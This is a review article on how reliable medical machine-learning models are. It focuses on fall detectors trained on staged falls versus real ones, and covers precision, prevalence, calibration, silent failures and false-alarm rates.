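# Reliability of Machine-Learning Models in Fall Detection and Medical Diagnosis

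## What a medical model must do to count as reliable

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), a program derives its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. Medicine uses such programs, called models, for many tasks. A wristband or pendant classifies its wearer's movements and calls for help after a fall. Hospital software computes each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and other programs look for tumours or bleeding in scans. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, propose diagnoses from a written description of the patient. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist* (Ramanathan and Trayanova, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved more than 1,200 medical AI algorithms since 1995.

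*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as consistency and stability over time and in different environments. A model can be very accurate on its developers' own test data and still be unreliable by this definition.

### From a signal to an alarm

Developers start with labelled examples. For a fall detector, each example is a few seconds of readings from an accelerometer, a sensor that measures changes in speed, and the label "fall" or "no fall". For a hospital risk model, each example is a set of entries from a patient's record, such as pulse rates and blood tests, and what later happened to the patient. For an image model, each example is a grid of pixel values and a specialist's assessment.

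The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, sometimes many millions. It turns each input into a score, usually between 0 and 1. The training procedure compares the score with the input's label, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. In older methods, experts choose the quantities that enter the formula, such as the interval between two heartbeats. Deep learning, which stacks many layers of simple calculations, finds its own quantities in the raw signal. Ramanathan and Trayanova point out that these quantities often match nothing a cardiologist can see on the tracing. They add that many labels are expert opinion rather than established fact, so the model reproduces the experts' mistakes.

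A model's score becomes a decision when someone picks a threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between a conservative operation and an advanced one, and clinicians often recommend the advanced operation at a probability of 10% or more. Choosing 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a real cancer. At 5% the limit would be nineteen, and at 40% three for every two. The threshold therefore depends on a judgement about how much worse a missed cancer is than needless surgery. Van Calster and colleagues want doctors to make that judgement on medical grounds, whereas many researchers look for the threshold that makes some statistic look best.

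### Measuring the errors

The ADNEX test covered 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. Of the 578 women the model placed in the high-risk group at the 10% threshold, 414 had cancer (true positives) and 164 did not (false positives). Of the 316 in the low-risk group, 296 had benign tumours (true negatives) and 20 had cancer (false negatives). The common measures all come from these four counts.

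| Measure | Definition | ADNEX at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of real cases that the model detects | 414 of 434, or 95% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the disease whom the model correctly leaves alone | 296 of 460, or 64% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | Share of positive results that are correct | 414 of 578, or 72% |
| Accuracy | Share of all results that are correct | 710 of 894, or 79% |
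| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 0.82 |

Sensitivity is the share of real events that a model flags, and specificity is the share of non-events that it correctly leaves unflagged. A nurse responding to an alarm doesn't yet know whether the event is real, so she needs the model's precision, which is the probability that an alarm is correct.

F1 is popular because it combines precision and sensitivity in one number, but it ignores true negatives, and its value changes if someone swaps the labels "disease" and "no disease". Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures on two criteria: whether a model with the correct probabilities gets the best expected value, and whether the measure is either purely statistical or properly accounts for the consequences of each kind of error. F1 was the only measure to fail both. ADNEX's probabilities were too low for the women in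 their data, and correcting them made accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold markedly worse.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay at 0.91 if every ADNEX probability were divided by 100. But no woman would then reach the 10% threshold, and the model would miss every cancer.

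Calibration measures how closely a model's predicted risks match the observed frequencies. Among women with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about 20% should have cancer. In the ADNEX test, there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model's probabilities implied.

Deciding whether to use the model requires a measure beyond these figures. Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit, which is the share of true positives minus the share of false positives, with the false positives weighted by their relative harm. At a 10% threshold, that weight is one ninth, and ADNEX scores 0.44. Performing the advanced operation on every woman scores 0.43. ADNEX added fairly little here despite its excellent AUROC, because almost half the women had cancer and the threshold allowed a lot of unnecessary surgery.

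### Why rare conditions produce mostly false alarms

Few medical models work on a population in which half the people are ill. Suppose 1,000 people take a test for a disease that 1% of them have, and the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Ten people have the disease, and the test finds nine of them. Of the 990 who do not, it clears 891 and wrongly flags 99. That makes 108 positive results, nine of them correct, and a precision of about 8%. In general:

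precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

ADNEX had far worse specificity than this imaginary test, but its precision was nine times as high because the prevalence was higher. Accuracy is even more misleading when prevalence is low. The imaginary test gives 900 correct results out of 1,000, while a program that returned "healthy" for everybody would give 990 without identifying anyone who was ill.

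Doctors find this hard too. *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites a survey in which 95 of 100 physicians put the precision of screening mammography at 70% to 80%, when the true figure was 7.8%.

Continuous monitoring makes false alarms a bigger problem because the model makes so many predictions. A wearable device that scores every ten-second stretch of movement, day and night, produces 8,640 scores a day. Even at a specificity of 99.9%, about nine of them will be false alarms, while real falls are rare. For such devices, the useful figure is the false alarm rate, the number of false alarms per hour or day of monitoring.

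Hospitals already have some experience of how many false alarms people will tolerate. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reports that, in earlier observational studies, roughly 72% to 99% of intensive-care monitor alarms required no action. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, logged 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments, about one every 30 seconds at the two busier sites. Staff confirmed alarms more slowly as the number rose. An extra 128 alarms an hour added one second to the typical response to high-severity alarms, while only about five extra an hour added a second for low-severity ones. This evidence suggests that alarm fatigue is real and mainly reduces the attention staff give to minor alarms.

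### Data from somewhere else

Every figure so far depends on who was in the test. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) distinguish several sources of shift. A clinic may use a different scanner or protocol, or patients may have a variant of the disease that the training data lacked. The input may also suffer corruption, which is degradation, such as noise, blur, a displaced sensor or missing values, that leaves the patient's true condition unchanged.

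The data a model receives in use can differ subtly from the data it was trained on. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes an eye-disease model that worked well on scans from one make of machine but failed on another until its developers added a step to convert the images. Winkler and colleagues imagine a model that predicts infection after knee replacement, built from the records of a private clinic with young, mostly healthy patients and then sold to a public hospital whose patients are older and less healthy.

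Benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on held-out data from the same source as the training data, cannot show any of this. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) write in *From Algorithm to Bedside* that it "almost always overstates real-world performance". For clinical credibility, they require at least external validation, which tests the model on patients from a place that supplied none of the training data. Even external validation only shows how the model performs in the places tested.

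### Silent failures

A silent failure is a wrong output or a missing alarm with no sign that anything is wrong. For example, a fall detector sends nothing while its wearer lies on the floor, or an image model labels a melanoma "benign" with 98% confidence. Missing data can also cause silent failures. Challen and colleagues give the example of a system that returns a low risk because it never received the relevant test results. Other failures are visible, so people can correct them. When a fall detector shows a low-battery warning, its owner charges it, and when screening software rejects a blurred photograph, the nurse takes another.

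Nobody steps in after a silent failure, and doctors work in conditions that make such failures easy to miss. Challen and colleagues report that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when their shift is ending. People also seem most likely to accept a result uncritically when a system labels a case as normal. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a randomised experiment with 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians an image-based explanation of the advice did not significantly reduce this loss.

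A hospital can work out a model's precision from its alarm log by checking what became of each flagged patient, but the log doesn't include the ill patients the model missed. To measure sensitivity, someone has to check the patients who triggered no alarm for those who were ill, and few hospitals have staff to spare for that. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that only 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI tools at all after installing them in 2024, mostly without a continuous check for drift.

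### Recognising bad input and handing over

No model will be free of errors, so a reliable one needs some way to reveal failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for torn knee ligaments on magnetic resonance scans. Metal from an earlier operation distorts the image. The software should detect that the scan is abnormal and pass it to a human reader, but if it does this too often, readers will start to ignore it.

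The usual tool is failure detection, which uses a score, most often the model's own confidence, to flag outputs that are likely to be wrong. Calibration alone does not ensure that the score separates wrong answers from right ones. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 patients an answer with 95% confidence, about 50 of those answers will be wrong, and the score cannot distinguish them from the rest.

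Bungert and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on four kinds of biomedical image. For each score, they removed cases one at a time, least confident first, and averaged the error rates among the cases left after each removal. A good score lowers this average by removing the errors early. For skin photographs from the same sources as the training data, the simplest score gave an average of about 0.5%. When the test images showed types of lesion missing from the training data, the average rose to 49%, about what a coin toss would give, and the other eight scores did little better or slightly worse. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) found in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* that even without a shift between training and test images, no advanced method consistently beat the simplest one across six sets of medical images.

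*A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata* reports a more hopeful result. Its classifier of bone lesions on X-rays never had a confidence above 0.76 in the malignant cases it missed, so sending every prediction below 0.80 to a doctor would have caught them all. However, the researchers derived that rule from those same errors, using data from the same collection as the training images. Bungert and colleagues found that confidence scores were less reliable on unfamiliar lesions.

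Another approach is to compare the outputs of several models. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) trained five additional models to detect bleeding in the brain and used their agreement with the main model as a measure of confidence. When the main model reported a bleed, warnings of low agreement improved accuracy at every prevalence. When it reported no bleed, and bleeds were rare, the false warnings often outweighed the gain. Low prevalence is again the cause, because almost all negative readings are then correct and almost all warnings about them are therefore wrong. This weakness matters because every missed bleed is a negative reading.

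A model and its safe fallback must keep working as diseases become more or less common and hospitals replace equipment. *Validation is not enough* found that the calibration of hospital models can decay after deployment even while they still rank patients well. Reliability thus requires few misses, a false alarm rate that staff or wearers can live with, predicted risks that match how often events occur, detection of unusable input, a safe fallback and performance that lasts. None of these has a universal pass mark. Sebin and Karaman Sebin argue that acceptable rates depend on the use, the alternatives and the staff available, and that each hospital should set its own limits in advance.

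### What a perfect record proves

When a detector misses no events in its trial, the rule of three gives a quick estimate of the highest miss rate compatible with that result. Eypasch's *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) explains the rule, which he takes from the statistician Hanley. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of missing none of n independent events is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest compatible miss rate, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n exceeds about 30.

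So a model that misses none of 100 events could still have a miss rate as high as 3%. With no misses in 20 events, the exact upper limit is 14%. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which had reported a vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, and found upper limits from 0.4% to 12%.

This upper limit is a worst case. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) as a single best estimate, which for 100 events is 0.4%. But anyone who wants to promise a low miss rate has to use the upper limit, which is hard to lower when events are rare. The n in the formula counts only real falls or real cases of disease, not hours of monitoring or healthy participants. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses no more than 1% of cases, a trial needs about 300 cases and no misses. At a prevalence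 of 1%, that means testing some 30,000 people. The calculation also assumes that the events are independent and resemble the ones the model will face later. Three hundred falls by ten people carry less information than 300 falls by 300 people, and if the people in the trial differ from the eventual users, the limit does not apply to those users.

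## Fall detectors trained on staged falls and tested on real ones

*Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) cites research in which up to 47% of older people who fell without injury could not get off the floor without help. Half of the elderly people who lay there for hours died within six months, even if the fall had not injured them. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* (Aziz, Klenk and colleagues, 2017) cites a study in which nearly 80% of older people with an emergency call system did not use it after a fall. An automatic detector should call for help without the wearer doing anything.

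### How a detector turns movement into an alarm

The accelerometer in a fall detector takes readings along three perpendicular axes, in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity at the Earth's surface. Most detectors first combine the three readings into one magnitude:

M = √(ax² + ay² + az²)

M, the magnitude of the acceleration the sensor measures, stays the same however the wearer turns the device. It is 1 g when the wearer stands still. It drops towards zero while the body is falling, because a sensor in free fall registers no weight, and it jumps when the body hits something. If the person then lies still, M returns to 1 g.

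Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, describe a typical learned detector. Their software searches the signal one second at a time for peaks of at least 1.4 g and cuts out a 26.5-second window around each one. The first second covers the descent and the next covers the impact. In the remaining 24.5 seconds the person either lies still or gets up.

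The software then reduces the window to five numbers, called features: the lowest value of M before the peak, the height of the peak, the similarity of the impact to an average fall, whether a regular rhythm follows (a sign that the person is walking and has not just fallen), and the amount of movement in the rest of the window. A classifier combines these features into a score, and a score above 0.5 sets off the alarm. Of the classifiers compared, a support vector machine (SVM) performed best. An SVM looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the falls and the other movements in the training data.

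### Why developers stage falls

Developers need recordings of falls to train such a classifier, but real falls are rare. *The FARSEEING real-world fall repository* (Klenk, Schwickert and colleagues, 2016) gives a rate of about 0.3 falls per person per year for older people living at home. At that rate, recording 100 falls would take some 300 person-years, or about 100,000 days. With a battery that lasts ten days, this would require about 10,000 recordings.

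Klenk and colleagues built their collection, FARSEEING, by pooling data from several institutions and recording mostly high-risk patients, who can fall more than three times a year. By the end of 2015 they had sensor recordings of 347 reported falls. Two experts independently searched each recording for the fall, using the wearer's account of when and how it happened. The final set had 208 verified falls by 94 people with an average age of 76.

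Asking volunteers to fall onto a mattress is far easier than recording real falls. FallAllD, a public collection of staged falls, contains 35 kinds of fall and 44 everyday activities by 15 people aged 21 to 53. In *An analytical comparison of datasets of Real-World and simulated falls*, Casilari and Silva (2022) compared 18 such collections with the two public sets of real falls, FARSEEING (22 falls) and a set from people with multiple sclerosis (49 falls). They computed 15 statistics from the two seconds around each impact. The average peak acceleration was 5.8 g in FallAllD, 4.6 g in FARSEEING and 3.5 g in the multiple sclerosis set.

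Casilari and Silva offer several reasons why staged falls are more violent than real ones. People who fall by accident grab at furniture, stretch out an arm or bend their knees, which softens the impact, but volunteers have agreed to fall and know that the landing is padded. Volunteers also tend to start from a standstill in an empty room and lie motionless afterwards, whereas patients in FARSEEING fell while opening a door, picking something up or pushing a wheeled walker. Adding more kinds of staged fall doesn't seem to help much. FallAllD has more kinds than any other collection, yet it differed significantly from the multiple sclerosis falls on 13 of the 15 statistics.

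In some staged collections, the sensor's limited range also hides the difference. A sensor limited to 2 g on each axis cannot record a magnitude above 3.46 g, however hard the impact. The falls in three of the 18 collections appear gentle for this reason, and Casilari and Silva advise against using those collections.

### The first tests on real falls

Bagalà and colleagues tested 13 published fall-detection algorithms on 29 real falls, mostly by patients with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease that causes frequent falls. The algorithms applied fixed rules and did not use machine learning. The best one required the magnitude of acceleration, M, to dip below 0.65 g and then exceed 2.8 g, with a high enough downward speed and a trunk that stayed tilted afterwards. Its developers had reported 100% sensitivity and 100% specificity on staged falls. In the test on real falls,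 its sensitivity was 83% and its specificity was 97%, with about five false alarms a day.

Average sensitivity across the 13 rules was 57%. Many of the rules detected a fall only if the wearer ended up lying down, but some patients had landed on their knees or buttocks, or against a table. Bagalà and colleagues set the thresholds for two simpler rules loosely enough to catch every fall in the collection, but those two produced between 22 and 85 false alarms in a single day's recording.

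Aziz and colleagues tried to make staged falls more realistic by showing ten young adults video clips of nursing-home residents falling and training them to imitate the falls. They also recorded near-falls, in which the person stumbles and recovers, so that the classifier would learn not to flag them. An SVM trained on these recordings detected eight of ten real falls by older people, and both missed falls were by the same patient. It raised 10 false alarms in 214 hours in a nursing home and 26 in 172 hours among hospital patients, or roughly one to four per 24 hours. The result is encouraging, but with ten falls the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 44% to 97%.

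Palmerini and colleagues trained and tested only on real falls, using 143 from FARSEEING, and measured false alarms on 180 hours of ordinary daytime activity. Their SVM caught 81% of the falls and gave 0.56 false alarms an hour. With a lower threshold it caught 94%, at 2.8 false alarms an hour. With a stricter one it gave a false alarm only about every 17 hours but missed almost half the falls. At the first setting, the SVM wrongly flagged about a hundred of the more than 20,000 peaks above 1.4 g in the 180 hours. They considered that rate, about one false alarm every two hours, unacceptable for a product, although the classifier's AUROC was 0.993.

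### Six methods on staged and real falls

These studies each used different methods and data, so they don't show how much of the loss comes from the move from staged to real falls. *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* (Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues, 2026) measured this by running the same tests on six methods. The staged data were 465 falls from FallAllD, by 14 people with a sensor at the waist. The real data were 150 falls from FARSEEING, by 54 people with a sensor on the lower back. All six methods received the magnitude M in three-second windows, and no model was tested on people whose data it was trained on.

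The methods differ in how they represent those three seconds:

- Mantis is a foundation model, a neural network that had already learned general patterns from many other kinds of time series. The team then trained it further on falls.
- MiniRocket compares the signal with a large number of fixed small patterns and counts how often each one matches.
- QUANT divides the window into smaller and smaller intervals and records how the readings are distributed in each.
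- WEASEL and MrSQM turn the signal into strings of symbols and look for telling combinations, much as a spam filter looks for telling phrases.
- FallLM, the team's own method, also uses symbols, but very few of them.

FallLM averages M over each of the three seconds and writes each average as a letter from a (lowest) to e (highest). It then adds a word for the highest peak in the window: "low" below 1.8 g, which is typical of walking, "medium" from 1.8 to 2.5 g, and "high" above that. A final word describes how far the peak stands out from the rest of the window. The classifier gives each combination a weight. In the version trained on real falls, the sequence b-d-c counts towards a fall when the peak is medium (+1.83) and against one when it is low (−0.98).

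Many earlier studies tested detectors on pre-cut windows, with the fall always in the same place. Aderinola and colleagues made each detector search the whole recording, one second at a time, as a worn device would have to. An alarm was correct if its window overlapped the period from 3 seconds before the impact to 20 seconds after it. All other alarms counted as false, and a burst of alarms counted as one. In *costream*, Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025) tested five classifiers on both pre-cut windows and whole recordings. The best classifier differed between the two tests in 6 of 20 comparisons, though QUANT came first overall in both.

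The table shows the results of the six methods. "Staged to real" means the method was trained on staged falls and tested on real ones.

| Method | F1, staged to staged | F1, staged to real | Precision, staged to real | Recall, staged to real | F1, real to real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| MiniRocket | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| QUANT | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
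| WEASEL | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| MrSQM | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| FallLM | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Mantis had a recall of 0.99 on staged falls but only 0.37 on real ones, so it missed almost two real falls in three. Recall dropped in the same way for MiniRocket, QUANT and WEASEL. Their precision stayed high because they detected only the real falls that looked most like staged ones. Such a detector gives the wearer no sign that it has missed a fall, and its low number of false alarms would make it seem trustworthy.

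The methods can detect real falls when trained on them. In the last column, Mantis reached 0.83 after such training, and three other methods came within 0.03 of that. Most of the drop in scores therefore comes from the staged training data.

FallLM's score dropped the least, from 0.74 to 0.67, and was the highest of the six on real falls after staged training. Its lead is uncertain, because QUANT was only 0.05 behind and FallLM's score varied between the five test groups with a standard deviation of 0.09. FallLM's score also had less room to drop, since it started well below the others. Still, anyone choosing a detector by its score on staged falls would have picked Mantis and ranked FallLM last.

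Alizadeh, Bogdan and colleagues (2021) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Support Vector Machine Classifiers Show High Generalizability in Automatic Fall Detection*. They trained an SVM on staged falls from another collection, SisFall, and it detected at least 14 of 15 FARSEEING falls in every repetition. But they tested it on pre-cut 2.5-second windows, and the only everyday activity in the test came from the four seconds before each fall. The SVM still wrongly flagged 6% of these ordinary windows, or 13% when the windows overlapped. Alizadeh and colleagues compare the 6% with earlier rates of 0.1 to 0.5 false alarms an hour. That comparison is too generous, because an hour contains 1,440 windows, and flagging 6% of them would produce about 86 false alarms if the wearer were active throughout. The other two classifiers in the study did far worse, with one flagging about three-quarters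 of the ordinary windows.

### Training with very few real falls

If staged falls are a poor substitute for real ones, developers need to know how many real falls are enough. Aderinola and colleagues trained each method on 1% to 100% of the 112 real falls in the training data, while keeping all the recordings of everyday activity.

When trained on two falls, FallLM reached an average F1 of about 0.35, but its results varied a lot depending on whether those two falls were typical. Mantis reached 0.11, giving very few alarms, nearly all of them correct. MrSQM and WEASEL detected no falls. The ranking changed with more training falls, and all the methods came close to their best performance with 25% to 50% of the data (28 to 56 falls). FallLM stopped improving at an F1 of 0.64 because further examples did not reduce its false alarms.

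A few dozen real falls improved Mantis more than hundreds of staged ones did. Recording 28 falls among older people living at home would still take more than 80 person-years at their usual rate of falling. Among patients who fall three times a year, it would take nine or ten person-years, which a single well-funded study could collect.

### Why impact in g carries over, and why soft falls go undetected

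Aderinola and colleagues attribute FallLM's smaller drop in performance to its word for absolute impact. A peak of 2.5 g is the same physical event in a laboratory and in a patient's bathroom, but the exact shape of the signal depends on how people fall. MrSQM's results support this explanation. It uses the same kind of letters as FallLM but has no impact word, and its precision dropped from 0.91 to 0.42 on real falls.

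The team also tested FallLM with different versions of the impact word. F1 on real falls was 0.42 without the word, with many false alarms, and 0.67 with the three-level version. A finer scale of 12 levels, with boundaries learned from the staged data, did best on staged falls, with an F1 of 0.79. On real falls, its F1 dropped to 0.46 and it missed about two-thirds of them. Evidently, measuring in g is not enough, and the levels also have to be coarse, with boundaries that do not come from the staged falls.

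The same impact word makes FallLM miss gentle falls. In the version trained on FallAllD, the 20 combinations that pointed most strongly to a fall all included a high impact, meaning one above 2.5 g. In the version trained on FARSEEING, some of the strongest combinations had a medium impact. The gentlest of the 143 real falls that Palmerini and colleagues analysed peaked at 1.6 g, which FallLM would put in the same class as walking.

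Training on staged falls made FallLM stricter about what it classified as a fall. Compared with the version trained on real falls, it had higher precision (0.68 against 0.52) and lower recall (0.67 against 0.87). The higher precision gave it a slightly better F1 despite the lower recall.

In Bagalà and colleagues' earlier test, the best rule, with a threshold of 2.8 g, mainly missed forward falls and falls against a wall or onto a bed or sofa. Bagalà and colleagues add that more than half of all falls by elderly patients in acute hospital wards happen at the bedside, during a transfer or while getting up. A soft fall can still be harmful, since someone who slides down a wall may be just as unable to get up. Lowering the threshold could cause false alarms, because vigorous everyday movements produce accelerations in the same medium range as soft falls. Aderinola and colleagues describe FallLM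 as a way to test the principle and do not consider it ready for use.

### From precision to false alarms per day

A precision of 0.84 doesn't measure how often a wearer will get false alarms, but this can be calculated from the FARSEEING recordings because each one contains exactly one fall.

Take QUANT, which had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.80 after training on real falls. On average it detects 0.80 falls per recording. These make up 84% of its alarms, so it gives 0.80 / 0.84 = 0.95 alarms per recording, of which 0.15 are false. A recording lasts 20 minutes, and 72 of them make 24 hours. That gives 0.15 × 72, or about 11 false alarms a day. In general:

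false alarms per day = 72 × recall × (1 − precision) / precision

The result depends on the length of the recordings, which differs between sources. Aderinola and colleagues state that theirs last 20 minutes. This agrees with the FARSEEING procedure, which keeps 10 minutes before each fall and at least 10 after it, and with the 1,200 seconds that Casilari and Silva report for the public files. Palmerini and colleagues worked mostly with 40-minute recordings from FARSEEING, and using that length would halve the figure. The *costream* study allows a direct check, because in it Aderinola and colleagues counted false alarms per hour. QUANT had a precision of 0.865 and a recall of 0.748 there, from which the formula gives 0.35 false alarms an hour, the same as the measured rate.

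By the same calculation, methods with similar F1 scores can differ widely in how many false alarms they give. After training on staged falls, MiniRocket and MrSQM had almost the same F1 on real falls (0.50 and 0.51), but MiniRocket would give about 3 false alarms a day and MrSQM about 67. FallLM, the most robust method by F1, would catch 67% of falls with about 23 false alarms a day, while QUANT would catch 48% with about 4.

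All these daily figures assume that the 20 minutes around a fall are typical of the whole day, which is doubtful. People usually fall while they are up and moving, so the recordings probably contain more activity than an average 20 minutes. If a wearer spends eight hours in bed without setting off the alarm, QUANT's 11 false alarms a day become 7. But someone who lies on the floor after a fall makes few movements that could cause a false alarm. Palmerini and colleagues measured 0.56 false alarms an hour on separate daytime recordings, at a similar sensitivity, which suggests that the estimate is at least roughly the right size.

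Precision would be much lower in daily use. The test recordings contain three falls an hour, while even a high-risk patient may have only three a year. Over a year, QUANT would detect two or three of those falls and give about 4,000 false alarms, or 11 a day, so only about one alarm in 1,700 would be real.

Developers can trade off some of these false alarms against missed falls by moving the threshold. In *costream*, weighting a missed fall ten times as heavily as a false alarm raised QUANT's recall from 0.75 to 0.89, but false alarms rose from about 8 to 40 a day.

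### The limits of a single set of real falls

Aderinola and colleagues deliberately did not adapt the models trained on staged falls, so the drop from 0.98 to 0.50 reflects training on staged falls alone. A manufacturer would probably adjust a model with whatever real recordings it had, and the team expects this to narrow the gap. They also paired each method with its usual classifier and used default settings for the established methods other than Mantis, so the scores apply to those combinations of method, classifier and settings.

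A more serious limit is that all the real falls came from FARSEEING, and Klenk and colleagues warn that it under-represents older people living at home. The verification procedure may also make detectors look better than they are. The experts could not find the fall in 77 recordings of reported falls, so the verified set excludes them. Some wearers may have misremembered the time, but the set would also lack any fall too gentle for an expert to recognise in the signal, which is the kind a detector is most likely to miss.

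A fall detector that works well on one set of real falls may not work as well on another. Palmerini and colleagues retested a threshold rule that, in its developers' own study, had caught 80% of real falls and given one false alarm about every 20 hours. On the FARSEEING falls, it caught 30% and gave a false alarm about every 73 minutes.

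## Fall detectors worn at home

### The long lie

A long lie is an extended time on the floor after a fall. *Camera-based fall detection using real-world versus simulated data* (Debard, Mertens and colleagues, 2015) lists dehydration, pressure ulcers and death among the consequences of a long lie. *Effectiveness of a Smartwatch App in Detecting Induced Falls* (Brew, Faux and Blanchard, 2022) cites research linking long lies to hospital admission, loss of everyday abilities and moves into long-term care.

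*Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, 2026) cites a study of people over 90. About 80% of those who fell could not get up alone after at least one fall, and three in ten lay on the floor for an hour or more. More than 80% of the falls happened when the person was alone.

Time on the floor may not cause all of this harm, since frail people are both less able to get up and more likely to die, but a detector can shorten that time. The review *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* found no confirmed reduction in falls or injuries from detection systems in hospitals and long-term care.

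### A watch and a phone in ordinary use

*Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* (Yasmin, Mahmud et al., 2025) describes a detector that uses an ordinary smartwatch on the left wrist and a phone in a harness on the right hip. The researchers trained it on staged falls and eight everyday activities performed by 16 students. A detector that uses only the watch can mistake hand-washing for a fall, because both produce accelerations of 15 to 20 m/s² at the wrist. The hip barely moves during hand-washing, so adding the phone raised the F1 score from 0.81 to 0.88. When the detector registers a fall, the watch prompts the wearer with "Did you fall?", and the answer becomes the label for the recording.

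Ten students then used the system at home for three hours a day over three days. It gave many false alarms, often when they went downstairs or lifted something heavy, activities missing from the training data. The team added the recordings that had set off alarms, with the students' answers, to the training data and retrained the model. When the same ten students repeated the laboratory test, F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.92. The score would probably be lower for new users, because the model had learned from these students' own movements.

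The team also tried adding the uneventful recordings, which made up most of the devices' data, to the training set. Precision reached 0.99, but recall dropped to 0.54 because the training set then contained more than 23,000 samples of ordinary movement and only 650 of falls. The team therefore kept the version trained only on the alarms.

A fairer test used eight people aged 60 to 92 who had supplied no training data. They also wore the devices at home for three hours a day over three days. The four people with the first model averaged 15, 19, 20 and 21 false alarms a day, or about six an hour. The four with the retrained model averaged 2, 4, 2 and 3 a day, or just under one an hour. At that rate, the retrained model would still give about 15 false alarms over 16 waking hours.

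Every count in the second group is lower than every count in the first. If people had been assigned to the models at random and the models were equally good, this would happen on average once in 70 trials. So the retraining probably helped, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the two groups may have moved differently. Among 15 people in the FARSEEING recordings, the number of movement peaks above 1.4 g in 12 hours ranged from 3 to 8,503. A trial in which each person used both models in turn would remove most of the effect of such differences.

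The comparison provides almost no evidence about missed falls. One participant reported three near falls, all of which the app detected, but the results for the older group mention no actual falls. The retrained model could have become worse at detecting real falls without anyone noticing. The app records a missed fall only if the wearer presses a button marked "FELL". Someone who is unconscious or badly hurt can't do that, so the most dangerous misses would be absent from any later training data.

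### Pendants and watches

Nursing-home residents fall often enough for a study to measure how many falls a detector misses. In *Evaluation of an Automated Falls Detection Device in Nursing Home Residents*, Lipsitz, Tchalla and colleagues (2016) gave 62 residents in Boston pendants with accelerometers to wear for six months. The pendants detected 17 of the 89 falls that staff recorded, or 19%. Of the 128 alarms, 111 matched no recorded fall within an eight-hour window. If everyone wore their pendant throughout the study, there was only about one false alarm per resident every 100 days.

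However, staff records can omit falls. For *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026) filmed residents of a Japanese care home for people with Parkinson's disease and related disorders. Two reviewers found 74 falls on the video. Staff had recorded only 21 of them, though every fall they recorded was real. If the Boston staff were similar, the pendant did miss most of the 89 falls, but some of its 111 "false" alarms may have been falls that nobody saw.

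*Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor* reports a much better result for the threshold rule that later did badly on the FARSEEING falls. During 15,500 hours of monitoring 16 older people, the rule detected 12 of 15 real falls. Because there were so few falls, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 52% to 96%.

Commercial services collect far more data, but only about falls that are detected or reported. *Home‐based monitoring of falls using wearable sensors in Parkinson's disease* used records from a Philips necklace that calls a response centre when it detects a fall or the wearer presses a button. The necklace's detection rate of over 95% comes from the maker's own validation of an algorithm it had developed largely on simulated falls.

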